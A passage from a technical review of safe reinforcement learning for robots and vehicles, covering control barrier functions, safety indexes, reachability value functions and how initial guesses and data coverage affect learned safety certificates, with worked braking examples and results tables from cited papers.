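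The second test used a chain of five simulated cars in which the learner controlled the fourth and had to keep a 2 m gap. The filter prevented every violation, whereas almost all unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well but still maintained the required gap, so in this test safety did not depend on successful learning.

These results give little evidence about how to find a good barrier. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid one. The pendulum's motor could also push inwards more than three times as hard as gravity pulled outwards at the edge of the region, which makes a valid barrier much easier to write.

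In *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) argue that such filters can make the motion jerky because they correct each action separately. They add that the 2019 method trains a network to imitate past corrections, and that the network's errors may harm learning. They instead train the actor with the given barriers as constraints, together with a condition that draws the system towards a target state. If the actor cannot satisfy all of these at once, a backup controller takes over and prioritizes the barriers. In two simulated tasks, this method had fewer violations than the baselines.

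### Tuning a few numbers

A barrier that measures only distance ignores speed, so it accepts a fast car just in front of the wall. Safety indexes correct for this by adding the rate at which the distance changes. With the sign reversed so that zero or above means safe, the index used by Ma and colleagues is

h = dⁿ − d_minⁿ + kḋ − σ,

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the smallest allowed distance and ḋ is the rate of change of d, which is negative when the obstacle is getting closer. The designer chooses the positive numbers n, k and σ. A larger k requires more distance at a given speed.

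Their algorithm, safe set actor-critic, takes these numbers from a published design rule intended to ensure that every state has an allowed action. The condition is that the next state must be safe if the current state is in the safe set, and otherwise h must rise by a fixed amount per step. The algorithm adds two networks to soft actor-critic. One predicts how far an action will fall short of the condition at the next step, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the dynamics. The other gives each state its own penalty weight, which grows where the policy breaks the condition.

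In 2021 tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, the policies had a few violations early in training and none after convergence. The competing constrained-learning methods kept committing violations at a low rate, but they collected more reward, partly by driving through hazards. In a simulated left turn at a busy intersection, the new method still had a cost rate of about 0.5%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other vehicles occasionally hitting the learner's car after it had stopped.

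The choice of numbers can matter a great deal. For the car with d_min and σ set to zero, full braking must be enough to stop h from falling at the edge of the safe set, which requires n·dⁿ⁻¹·v ≤ 5k. The table gives the smallest k that meets this condition at all speeds up to 20 m/s, ignoring the small effect of time steps.

| Exponent n | Smallest valid k | Distance required at 10 m/s | Distance required at 20 m/s |
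|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 10 m | 40 m |
| 1 | 4 | 40 m | 80 m |
| 2 | 1,280 | 113 m | 160 m |

With n = 1/2, the formula gives exactly the maximal safe set. With n = 2, the car has to stay four times as far away as necessary at 20 m/s, and eleven times as far as necessary at 10 m/s. A designer who fixes n = 2 cannot avoid this excess distance by tuning k.

*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses constrained reinforcement learning to adjust all three numbers along with the policy. The index is trained to reduce the average amount by which the best available policy falls short of the one-step condition. The policy learns fastest, the penalty weights more slowly and the index slowest, so the policy and weights have time to adjust to each index before it changes. The paper proves that training converges to a local optimum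 under standard assumptions about learning rates and smoothness.

Ma and colleagues compared the tuned index with a hand-made one with n = 2 and σ = 0.3. The hand-made index failed to give a reliably safe policy in the Safety Gym environments with larger obstacles, while the tuned index led to zero violations in every environment tested. In a small collision-avoidance problem, they started the tuning from the hand-made index and compared the result with a solution from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Tuning removed the irrecoverable states that the initial safe set contained. The final set lay inside the maximal safe set but did not fill it, which they attribute partly to the limited form of the index.

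The method thus corrected an initial guess that was too optimistic. It may be less effective at correcting one that is too conservative, because the loss is zero for any valid index, however small its safe set. If the initial k is valid but ten times too large, reducing it would not lower the loss.

### Turning the barrier into a reward

A critic can also correct some of a barrier's faults by looking further ahead than the barrier does. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certificated Actor-Critic*, give the learner the reward

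r = min{ h(x') − (1 − α)h(x), 0 }.

The reward is zero if the step meets the CBF condition and negative otherwise. If the total reward from a state with h ≥ 0 is exactly zero, every future step meets the condition, so the system never leaves the safe set. The trained critic is therefore a certificate for the policy.

Suppose the designer of the car's barrier writes only h = d, which is invalid as a CBF because it ignores speed. With α = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the condition roughly requires that the speed in m/s never exceed the distance in metres. At 20 m/s, a perfect critic would give the value zero only at distances of about 42.5 m or more, close to the true boundary of 40 m. The crude barrier does little harm here because the critic accounts for braking. But the designer also has to guess α, and with α = 0.01 the required distance at 20 m/s rises to 200 m.

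In practice, the method uses the exponential of this reward. Otherwise, a learner could accumulate less negative reward by failing early, which ends the episode. The actor first learns only to be safe, then also learns to reach a goal. In the second stage, each update moves the policy in the direction that most improves goal-reaching without reducing estimated safety.

Xie and colleagues tested how much the first stage matters on CartPole. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes that were safe.

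| Length of first stage | After first stage | After 100,000 steps of second stage | After 200,000 steps of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 30,000 steps | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A poorly trained safety policy was therefore only a temporary problem in this task. A simulated underwater vehicle in a pool with nine obstacles was harder to keep safe. It reached its goal in 86% of episodes and collided in 11%. The collision rate was 51% without the restriction on updates, and 31% to 33% with a weighted sum of safety and goal rewards. The barrier used only the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the vehicle moved forward at a constant speed, so the vehicle could not stop when it ran out of room to turn. The 11% collision rate also shows that a trained critic does not provide the exact theorem's guarantee.

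*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier both to filter actions during training and to penalise the policy when the filter intervenes. The aim is a policy that no longer needs the filter when deployed. The paper treats the robot as a point whose velocity the controller can set directly. Such a point can stop instantly, so its distance h to the nearest obstacle is already a valid CBF. If the proposed velocity would reduce h too quickly, the filter uses a short formula to add just enough velocity in the direction in which h rises fastest.

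They tested several versions in 1,000 random two-dimensional environments. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter off, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection, probably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. The combined method beat the penalty alone by only 0.8 percentage points with the filter off, which could be chance. When the team added random disturbances to the dynamics, the lead grew to 4.1 points.

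The same approach trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk around obstacles and climb stairs without a filter at run time. For the stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high, but caught its feet on them when trained without the barrier. These barriers are valid for the simplified point or foot, but this does not show that the whole robot can always follow the velocity they require.

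### What a wrong formula costs

In the car example, the effect of an error depends on its direction. If the designer assumes that the brakes are half as strong as they really are and writes h = d − v²/5, the barrier is still valid. It keeps about 85% of the maximal safe set over speeds of 0–20 m/s and distances of 0–100 m. The loss grows with speed, and at 20 m/s the barrier accepts only one third of the safe distances in this range.

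If the designer assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones, the barrier is h = d − v²/20. About 7% of the states it accepts in the same window are irrecoverable. For example, it accepts a distance of 20 m at 20 m/s, but the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s even with full braking.

This barrier can also cause a crash from a safe starting state. With α = 0.1 and ten steps a second, a car approaching the wall at 20 m/s starts to brake only just inside 40 m, and gently at first, when it already needs full braking to stop in time. The filter commands full braking about 25 m from the wall, and the car hits it at roughly 9 m/s. No improvement in the task policy would fix this, because the filter allows the approach.

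So and colleagues showed in 2023 that a standard recipe can fail even if the designer knows the actuator's limits. Their example is a double integrator at position p with velocity v and acceleration limited to between −1 and 1. It must stay at p ≥ 0. Force does not change position immediately, so the recipe adds velocity to the barrier. In their sign convention, where positive values mean unsafe, this gives

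B = −v − αp.

Here α is a coefficient in the barrier itself. The accepted states have B ≤ 0, so the speed towards the wall may be at most α times the distance. To stay on the boundary B = 0, the mass must decelerate at α²p, which exceeds its limit of 1 once p > 1/α². At α = 0.5, for example, staying on the boundary requires too much braking beyond p = 4, although the mass could still stop in time. Beyond p = 8, states on the boundary are irrecoverable.

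On an unlimited line, reducing α moves the problem further from the wall but doesn't remove it unless α = 0, which forbids all motion towards the wall. If the track is at most 4 units long, α = 0.5 is valid everywhere on it. The example therefore matters most for barriers that must cover a wide range of speeds and distances. With unlimited force, the recipe would work for any positive α, and So and colleagues note that many papers on CBFs ignore actuator limits.

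### Labelling the safe region

A designer who uses a neural network instead of a formula can still impose a hand-made guess through the training labels. The usual loss penalises the network if h is not negative at failures or if the one-step condition does not hold. So et al. point out that a network can satisfy both requirements with a tiny or even empty safe set. Many methods therefore add a third term that penalises negative h anywhere in a region labelled as safe.

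Suppose the states labeled safe include the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, from where it cannot avoid the wall. If h is zero or above at the start and negative at the end, the one-step condition must fail at the step where h becomes negative, so no network can make the full loss zero. Training can only move the error around, for example by violating the condition in states that are rare in the data. In the experiment by So and colleagues, an oversized label produced a network whose learned safe set was larger than the true one.

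If the label contains only states with d ≥ v²/5, a network can reach zero loss with exactly this region as its safe set. It could also learn a larger valid set, but this would not lower the loss. More training data does not change this, because the smaller set still satisfies the label.

Researchers have labeled as safe either the system's starting states or the states from which an existing policy avoided failure for a fixed number of steps. The second set can be too large if the number of steps is too small. Another approach adds a term that rewards a larger safe set, but So and colleagues object that this term stays above zero even for the best possible barrier, so the designer has to choose how much validity to give up for a larger set.

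### When the filter has no action left

In 2021, Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate in CRABS with a handwritten one and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This version earned low rewards and had many violations, so the problem was not just an overly cautious safe set. They suggest that the fixed barrier was hard for the policy to satisfy during training, and that the safeguard sometimes found no action that would keep the system inside the set.

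The same thing happens to the car and the double integrator when a barrier requires more braking than they can produce. The pendulum's motor in CRABS was also much weaker than the one in the 2019 study. It could not hold the pole still at many tilts well short of failure. Many of these states were irrecoverable, so a simple limit on the angle could not be a valid barrier. This may help explain why a hand-made barrier worked in one study and failed in the other. However, the CRABS comparison tested only one hand-made design, and a better one might have done well.

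Supporters of hand-made barriers have handled this problem differently. Cheng and colleagues use slack to limit the damage and leave learning the safe set to future work. Ma and colleagues keep the formula but correct its coefficients during training, and they propose neural networks as a more flexible form. Yang and colleagues use simplified models for which valid barriers are easy to write, and they plan to automate the search for barriers. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, developed by critics of hand-made certificates, instead replaces the formula with a learned safety value.

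## Whether the first guess of the value function washes out

Training a safety value function has to start from some initial values, and the results so far seem to conflict on how much these matter. The discounted update has a single solution, so the effect of the initial values should disappear. The undiscounted equation has false solutions as well as the correct one, and training can get stuck at a false one. An example with a single state is enough to show how both can be true.

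### One parked car

Suppose a car is parked 1 m from the wall and stays there, so its margin and true safety value are both 1. The undiscounted update replaces V with min{1, V}. This corrects an initial guess of 5 in one step but leaves any guess of 1 or less unchanged. A learner that starts with a guess of −1 therefore never classifies the car as safe.

With discounting, the update becomes V ← (1 − γ) · 1 + γ min{1, V}. Each sweep (one exact update of every state) multiplies the shortfall 1 − V by γ. If V starts at −1, the shortfall starts at 2, so after k sweeps V = 1 − 2γᵏ. V becomes positive, which is the correct sign, once γᵏ falls below one half. This takes 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that discounted updates also converge from any initial guess when the system must reach a target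 as well as avoid failure.

The formula 1 − 2γᵏ also gave the value of a doomed state k steps before failure. The number of sweeps needed to correct the parked car's value is therefore also the number of steps ahead at which the learner starts to miss an unavoidable failure.

| γ | Sweeps to correct a start at −1 | Sweeps to correct a start at −10 | Certain failure overlooked if at least this far away |
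|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 11 | 4 steps |
| 0.95 | 14 | 47 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 | 239 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,397 | 693 steps |

A lower γ removes a bad first guess faster, but it also makes the learner look less far ahead. Raising γ during training eases this tradeoff, because four sweeps at γ = 0.8 are enough to correct the sign. However, any shortfall left when γ reaches 1 is permanent. If the learner makes 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and then sets γ to 1, the parked car keeps a value of about 0.0003. The sign is correct, but a filter would treat the car as if it were touching the wall.

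### The guess as a final score

For larger systems, it helps to write out what n undiscounted updates compute. If V₀ is the first guess, the result is

Vₙ(x₀) = max over actions of min{ g(x₀), …, g(xₙ₋₁), V₀(xₙ) }.

The first guess acts as a score for the state the system reaches after n steps. After n updates, a state counts as safe only if the system can avoid failure for n steps and finish in a state that the guess classified as safe.

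*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* contains two theorems about such warm starts, in which a computation begins from a guess instead of from the margin g. From any start, the result ends at or below the true value. From a start that is at or above the true value everywhere, it ends exactly there. The proofs cover continuous time and worst-case disturbances, but the argument is short in discrete time:

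1. If one function is at or below another at every state, it is still at or below it after both have been updated.
2. One update brings any guess down to g or lower. From then on, it stays at or below a computation that started from g.
3. The computation that started from g gives the best possible lowest margin over a growing number of steps, and this falls to the true value. No guess can therefore end above the true value.
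4. The update leaves the true value unchanged. By line 1, a guess that starts at or above the true value can never fall below it, so by line 3 it must end exactly there.

If the first guess is too low in places, the updated values may never settle. Suppose a harmless system alternates between two states, and the guess gives them the values 1 and −1. The two values then swap at every update without end.

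If the first guess is a constant c, the updates end at the smaller of c and the true value. The resulting safe set is therefore correct if c is zero or above, and empty if c is negative. Starting at exactly zero is fragile in practice, because every safe state keeps the value 0 and a small numerical error can make that value negative.

A low guess does no harm if it is correct for the states where the system can end up. For example, the value for half-strength braking, d − v²/5, is too low for every moving car but correct for stationary ones. A car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s with full braking, which takes 40 updates to cover at ten updates per second of driving. After those updates, the guess is applied only to a stationary car, so the result is the true value, d − v²/10.

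The experiments in the 2019 paper are consistent with this. They used a double integrator that had to stay out of a band of positions. One initial guess lay below the true value and sloped the wrong way everywhere. It marked the whole state space as unsafe, and so did the final result. The paper calls this guess fairly unrealistic. A guess made of randomly placed circles converged exactly, as did an old solution computed for weaker controls, and the paper reports exact convergence from almost all initial guesses. It does not say how many were tried, so the results show that a bad outcome is possible but don't give a reliable estimate of how often it occurs.

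The larger test used a quadcopter with ten state variables whose mass and wind limits changed in flight. A grid over all ten variables would have been far too large, so the model was split into two parts with four variables each and one with two.

| Change | Start from the margin | Start from the old solution | Discounted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier drone, stronger wind | 3.7 hours | 2.8 hours | Unfinished after 18 hours |
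| Lighter drone, weaker wind | 0.68 hours | 0.67 hours | 1.12 hours |

When the drone becomes heavier, the old solution lies above the new one, and the second theorem guarantees an exact result. When it becomes lighter, only the first theorem applies, but the computation still reached the correct solution. In two of the three double-integrator tests that started too low, the warm start took longer than starting from the margin, in one case 9.3 seconds instead of 6.0. The discounted runs used an untuned discount factor of 0.999, so a better schedule might have been faster.

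*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports larger time savings on a similar quadcopter. After simulated flights revealed new wind limits, recomputing the safe set took 3.1 hours from scratch and 22 minutes starting from the old solution. Solving on a coarse grid first, and using that solution as the guess for the fine grid, reduced this to about 2 minutes.

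The theorems also suggest a way to use discounting and still get an exact answer. The solution of Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation is never below the true value, so undiscounted updates that start from it end at the true value. On a grid, a learner could first discount until the effect of the original guess has disappeared, then drop the discount to remove the bias. But these results are for grid computations that use known dynamics and update every state exactly in every sweep, and none of these conditions holds for an actor-critic learner.

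### Refining a barrier

Engineers often have a barrier that is roughly right. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) uses such a barrier as the first guess and applies the undiscounted update on a grid. If the updates converge, the result is a valid barrier, even if the original was not.

A robot can safely use the intermediate results if the starting barrier is valid, because every state that a later version accepts has a safe path into a set where the system can remain. If the starting barrier is too optimistic, acceptance after n updates only means that the system can avoid failure for n steps, so the filter is unreliable until the computation converges.

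In Tonkens and Herbert's cruise-control example, the initial barrier ignored friction and therefore underestimated how quickly the car could slow down. It was valid but too cautious, especially at high speed. The partly refined barrier kept the car safe, and the fully refined one let it hold its desired speed of 24 m/s for longer. Starting from the margin instead and stopping early produced an unsafe filter. In a second example, a barrier for a simulated quadrotor was unsafe in some situations and too restrictive in others, and refinement corrected both problems.

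The 2022 paper also claims that each update is at least as safe as the one before. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) narrows this claim, stating that from an arbitrary guess, the set may expand to include unsafe states along the way. Suppose a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but the guess wrongly accepts it at 30 m and rejects it at 32 m. The car can get from 32 m to 30 m in one step without braking, so the next update wrongly accepts it at 32 m too.

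Their remedy has two phases. The first replaces V(x) with the smaller of its current value and the best value at the next state. Values can then only fall, so the set shrinks to the largest part of the initial guess in which the controller can keep the system. The second phase switches back to the ordinary update, which can enlarge the set again without losing safety. A faster variant, HJ-Patch, runs only the first phase and updates only states near the boundary.

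The two-second rule from earlier, d ≥ 2v, shows what each phase does. The table gives the distance the car needs after each phase, ignoring the small effect of time steps.

| Speed | Two-second rule | After shrinking | After shrinking and growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 100 m | 90 m |

Shrinking removes the danger at 30 m/s but keeps the car farther from the wall than necessary at every speed. At 20 m/s, it excludes the correct distance of 40 m, because a car that brakes fully from there is only 10 m from the wall when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and the rule requires 20 m at that speed. Growing then recovers the maximal safe set. HJ-Patch only shrinks the set, so the first guess permanently limits the result, which is acceptable if the guess is nearly right but slightly too large.

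Tonkens and colleagues tested refinement on real robots, from both kinds of starting guess. In one test, a quadcopter began with a small safe region around its hovering position and flew past a fan successfully in 9 of 10 trials. In another, it assumed that all unseen space was free and then discovered a hidden obstacle. It updated its safe set in under two seconds and avoided the obstacle in all 10 trials. The comparison controllers failed every time, but they received no information about the wind or the obstacle, so the tests show the benefit of updating a certificate more than the effect of the starting guess. The models were known and had at most four state variables, and simulated sensors detected the wind and the obstacle.

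### Safety as a yes-or-no label

Discounting distorts the safety value, so Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, do without it. Their critic only records whether an action is safe. In the sign convention used here, 0 means safe and −1 means that failure is unavoidable. Let i(x) be −1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The equation is then

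b(x, u) = min{ i(x), max over u' of b(x', u') }.

It still has several solutions, but Castellano and colleagues proved what form they can take. One is false and labels every action unsafe. In each of the others, the states with at least one action labeled safe form a set where some policy can keep the system forever without failure, and no state outside the set can reach it.

Exact solutions are therefore never optimistic, but the learner may still find a set that is too small. Whether this can happen depends on whether the system can undo its movements. Suppose the car can drive forwards and brake but cannot reverse. The set d ≥ c + v²/10 is then a solution for every c ≥ 0, because a car that is too close to the wall can never get farther away. The learner could settle on an unnecessary gap of 10 m or 50 m. If the car can reverse, it can back away from the wall and enter any of these smaller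 sets from outside, so only c = 0 remains a solution.

To avoid the all-unsafe solution, Castellano and colleagues give the learner some state-action pairs that they know to be safe. For a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, they used a small grid of states near the upright position. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a neural network to the known safe pairs.
2. Run episodes using only actions that the network labels safe, and store the transitions.
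3. Use the equation to label the stored transitions, and add the unsafe ones to the training data.
4. Retrain until the network predicts every label correctly. Recompute the labels with the new network, and repeat until they no longer contradict it.

The network starts with only safe labels, so it probably marks too many actions safe at first and learns which are dangerous from failures. Castellano and colleagues observed that the known safe pairs help prevent the network from ending up marking every action unsafe, but they did not report how often this happens without those pairs.

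Over five random seeds, the method had fewer failures during training than a critic trained on the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.9999. The method's final policy was safe in almost every episode. The discounted critic reached 100% safety only with strict thresholds, which left it fewer actions to choose from. The system has just two state variables and five actions, and the network's labels agree with the equation only on the sampled transitions.

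A high first guess is right for pure safety problems but can be wrong when the task is to reach a goal. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) gives an example with two actions. One leaves the system where it is, and the other reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the attempt. Any value of 1/2 or more for staying put satisfies the undiscounted equation. A learner that starts with 0.9 for that action can therefore keep that value forever, and it would stay put and never reach the goal. The two kinds of problem differ because the true probability of reaching a goal is the smallest solution of its equation, whereas the true safety value is the largest solution of its own.

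### What remains with a neural network

On a grid, the theorems support starting with a high guess and not discounting. For the car at speeds up to 20 m/s, this would give the exact answer after about 40 sweeps. With a neural network, this approach is much less reliable, because fitting the network adds new errors in every round and the undiscounted update corrects only overestimates.

The parked car shows how these errors can build up. Suppose the learner starts at the correct value of 1, and each fit adds an independent random error of about 0.01. The next update removes any excess above 1 but leaves any shortfall in place. After 10,000 rounds, the average shortfall would be about 0.8, and the learner would classify roughly a third of such cars as unsafe. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the average shortfall would stay near 0.06. Discounting also limits the effect of later fitting errors,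 then, and this may be a better reason to use it than protection against a bad first guess.

Wang and Zhang (2026) encounter the same asymmetry in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they learn from a fixed set of recorded data. They start with all states outside the failure set and train a series of networks, each of which removes states that have no safe continuation in the previous set. Later networks can remove states that were wrongly kept, but they can't restore states that were wrongly removed. If each round wrongly removed 0.1% of the remaining safe states, 100 rounds would remove almost 10%, not counting states removed because their safe continuations had been.

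Wang and Zhang therefore protect states from which a recorded trajectory stayed safe for long enough, and remove others only if the estimated chance of a safe continuation is very low. Their guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a limit on the networks' errors, though nobody can check that limit at every state of a continuous system. For example, suppose that in every state of some safe region, the recorded behaviour stays in the region at least 10% of the time. If the networks' estimates are off by at most 3 percentage points, any threshold between 3% and 7% keeps the whole region and eventually removes every irrecoverable state.

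In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) train a network so that its safe set grows towards the true one from inside. They point out that a network's error can have either sign, so a single network trained for many obstacle layouts can accept unsafe states in rare ones. Their training maximises the volume that the network classifies as safe, subject to an inequality that should keep the learned value at or below the true one, and searches for counterexamples. The warm-start theorems give a similar one-sided guarantee on a grid without special training, but ordinary network training does not preserve it.

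Finite training also leaves more of the guess in place than the sweep counts suggest, because learners usually move an estimate only part of the way towards its target. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, correcting the parked car at γ = 0.99 takes 693 updates of that state instead of 69. Training from both a low and a high start can show how much of the guess remains. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) runs one discounted computation from below the true discounted value and another from above. The true value lies between the two results whenever the computation stops, so its sign is certain wherever they have the same sign. Two neural critics started this way would not give a proof, but a large gap between them would show that the starting values still matter.

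No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to change only the starting values of a neural safety critic and measure the resulting safe set. The closest test, in Vu's *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a simulated system with three state variables. Its critic has nine weights and estimates a task cost that includes a barrier term, so it is not a safety value function. The critic also determines the control directly, so bad starting weights produce bad actions from the start.

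Vu chooses the starting weights by fitting a model to recorded data, planning five trajectories with it and matching the critic's actions to the planned ones. With these weights, training converged from all five initial states tested. Of three other sets of starting weights, one led to convergence from a single initial state and two from none. Vu proves a bound on the convergence time that does not depend on the starting weights, but the proof assumes that the system and the weights stay within certain limits. Poor starting weights may have taken the system or the weights outside those limits, where the guarantee does not apply. Five initial states on one system are weak evidence about safety critics in general, but they show that starting weights can matter in practice despite a convergence theorem.

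No update rule can correct the value of a state that the data never cover. In a table, such a state keeps its starting value, so it stays classified as safe if it started at 1 and as unsafe if it started at −1. In a network, training on nearby states changes its value, but not necessarily in the right direction.

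## What exploration must cover, and pessimism about the rest

Designers can deal with states missing from the training data by widening the data, for example by starting episodes from unusual states, or by training the critic to rate unfamiliar states or actions as dangerous. This pessimism can reduce failures, but it can also make the safe set too small, and in some experiments a crude version made the filter less safe.

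### Where the updates stop

A critic's training loss is the average, over the stored transitions, of the squared temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between an estimate and its target. A state that never appears in the data adds no term to this average, so no update directly corrects its value estimate.

Gaps can also make the values of recorded states wrong. Suppose a recording of a car ends 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and no other recording continues from there. The critic's value for that last state enters the target for the state before it, but no data correct it. If the value is −1, the undiscounted update for a fixed policy passes −1 back to every earlier state in the recording, although the car could still have stopped 5 m short of the wall. If the value is 100, the earlier states get the lowest recorded margin, 45, which is much too high.

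Untested actions cause a different problem, because the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that all ten actions available in a state lead to failure, with a true value of −1, and that none of them appear in the data. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten is about 0.5 on average. The actor picks that action, and the state looks safe. A learner that drives the car itself will discover the mistake when it tries the action and fails, but a learner limited to a fixed set of recordings can't discover it.

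Most simulators end an episode at the first failure, so the data include almost none of the failure set. At 20 m/s and ten steps a second, the car moves 2 m per step, so its data contain no position more than 2 m past the wall. The critic has to extrapolate to positions beyond that. Although the car cannot reach them without failing first, a certificate that classifies them as safe violates the first CBF condition. Because networks are smooth, wrongly high values behind the wall can also raise the values just in front of it.

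A cautious actor leaves unexplored the states that determine the size of the safe set. Suppose the critic wrongly sets the minimum braking distance at 20 m/s to 60 m, and the learner's only feedback is whether the car has failed. The filter brakes fully at 60 m every time and the car stops 20 m short of the wall, so no episode shows that the limit is too large. If exploration delayed braking by one step, the car would be at 58 m, and stopping safely from there would justify a limit of 58 m. Ten such tests, each starting 2 m closer, would bring the limit down to the correct 40 m. However, the learner would have no way to detect that 40 m was the true limit, and an eleventh test from 38 m would end in a crash at about 4.5 m/s. A graded margin would show the spare distance shrinking towards zero, so the learner could stop testing in time.

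The direction of the remaining error therefore depends both on how unseen states look to the critic and on who chooses the data.

| Source of the data | Unseen states look safe | Unseen states look unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own driving, guided by its critic | Set starts too large and shrinks after failures | Set is too small and tends to stay so |
| A fixed set of recordings | Set stays too large, and failures appear only in use | Set stays too small |

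### Validity and coverage on CartPole

In 2023, Tan and colleagues measured both kinds of error on CartPole, where failure means the pole tilts by 12° or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. They trained a deep Q-network for two million steps. This critic needs no separate actor because it can compare the two actions, pushing left or right. With their reward of 1 per step until failure and γ = 0.99, values should again lie between 0 and 100, and the safety threshold was 50.

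They then sampled states to estimate each certificate's validity (the share of states where its conditions hold) and coverage (the share it accepts). A state x counts against the validity of a certificate h if h accepts x and either x is a failure or no action leads to a next state x' with h(x') ≥ 0.9h(x). A certificate that rejects every state therefore has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.

Tan and colleagues tested three changes to ordinary training. They bounded the network's output between 0 and 100. They added a training term that pushes the value towards 0 at states sampled from the failure set, which the designer knows in advance. This supplies data that is missing when episodes end at failure. They also started episodes from more diverse states. The table shows results, averaged over five random seeds, for the three settings with diverse starts but without one or both of the other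 changes.

| Setting | Return (maximum 500) | TD error | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived by a filtered random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bounded output nor failure samples | 493 | 2.43 | 0.476 ± 0.140 | 0.767 ± 0.146 | 9.4 |
| Bounded output only | 500 | 2.09 | 0.752 ± 0.130 | 0.477 ± 0.141 | 21.3 |
| Failure samples only | 465 | 0.96 | 0.603 ± 0.046 | 0.595 ± 0.048 | 21.3 |

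Combining the bounded output with failure samples raised validity to about 100%, but coverage was lower than with the unmodified network. Keeping both changes but returning to CartPole's usual narrow range of starting states left validity at about 100% and reduced coverage further.

The unmodified network's safe set was larger almost entirely because it included more states where a condition failed. A state can break the conditions only if the certificate accepts it. If coverage and the share of violations come from the same sample, subtracting the second from the first therefore gives the share of states that the certificate accepts and that meet the conditions. This is 24% for the unmodified network, 23% with the bounded output and 20% with failure samples. Some of the violations may be mild, because the second condition forbids h from falling by more than a tenth per step, even well inside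 the safe set.

Different gaps in the data thus had opposite effects in the same task. Without failure samples, little in training pushed the network's values down deep inside the failure set, and the certificates overlapped with that set. With failure samples but a narrow range of starting states, the network learned that failures had a value of 0, but its data contained good outcomes only near the upright position. It probably extrapolated low values to the states in between, which made the safe set too small. Diverse starting states provided data for that region.

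### Why good scores hid bad certificates

The usual measures of training progress did not reveal these differences. All three settings in the table had nearly perfect returns, and the one with the lowest TD error had lower validity than the bounded network.

The return measures how well the greedy policy balances the pole, and a competent policy rarely leaves near-upright states. A filter has to evaluate states that a different, possibly unsafe policy reaches. When Tan's team applied their filters to a random policy, the three certificates in the table kept the pole up for only 9 to 21 steps on average. A random policy in standard CartPole usually lasts about 20 steps without any filter, so the certificates gave little or no protection.

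The TD error covers more of the state space, since the team averaged it over 10,000 uniformly sampled states, but it only measures whether the values of successive states are consistent. A critic that gives every state the value 100 would have a TD error of exactly zero on any step without failure, because the target is 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100. Its errors would be large only on steps that end in failure, which may be a small part of the sample. With a threshold of 50, this critic would accept every state, including the failures.

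Validity was a better predictor of safety, since the settings with the highest validity protected the random policy best. Still, none kept it safe in every episode. Tan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to validity being measured on a sample, because even a score near 100% can miss states where the filter has no suitable action.

### Which recordings teach a filter

Diverse starting states are easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a real robot, where somebody would have to place the machine half-fallen and moving at speed. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained actor-critic certificates from fixed recordings of three simulated walking robots. Some recordings came from an expert policy, some from a random one, and others from a mixture of skill levels. They replaced the recorded rewards with 1 per step until failure and used the certificates to filter random actions.

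Filters trained on recordings of random behaviour did well on all three robots and were the best on two. The expert rarely stumbles, so its data contain few examples of bad actions leading to falls, which a filter for random actions needs. However, the test favoured random recordings because the filter also had to judge random actions. A filter for a fairly competent task policy might benefit from different data.

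Random recordings can also leave the learner with a weak actor, which makes the safe set too small, as with the gently braking car. Tan's team expected this to make filters safer but more restrictive, and left measuring the effect to later work.

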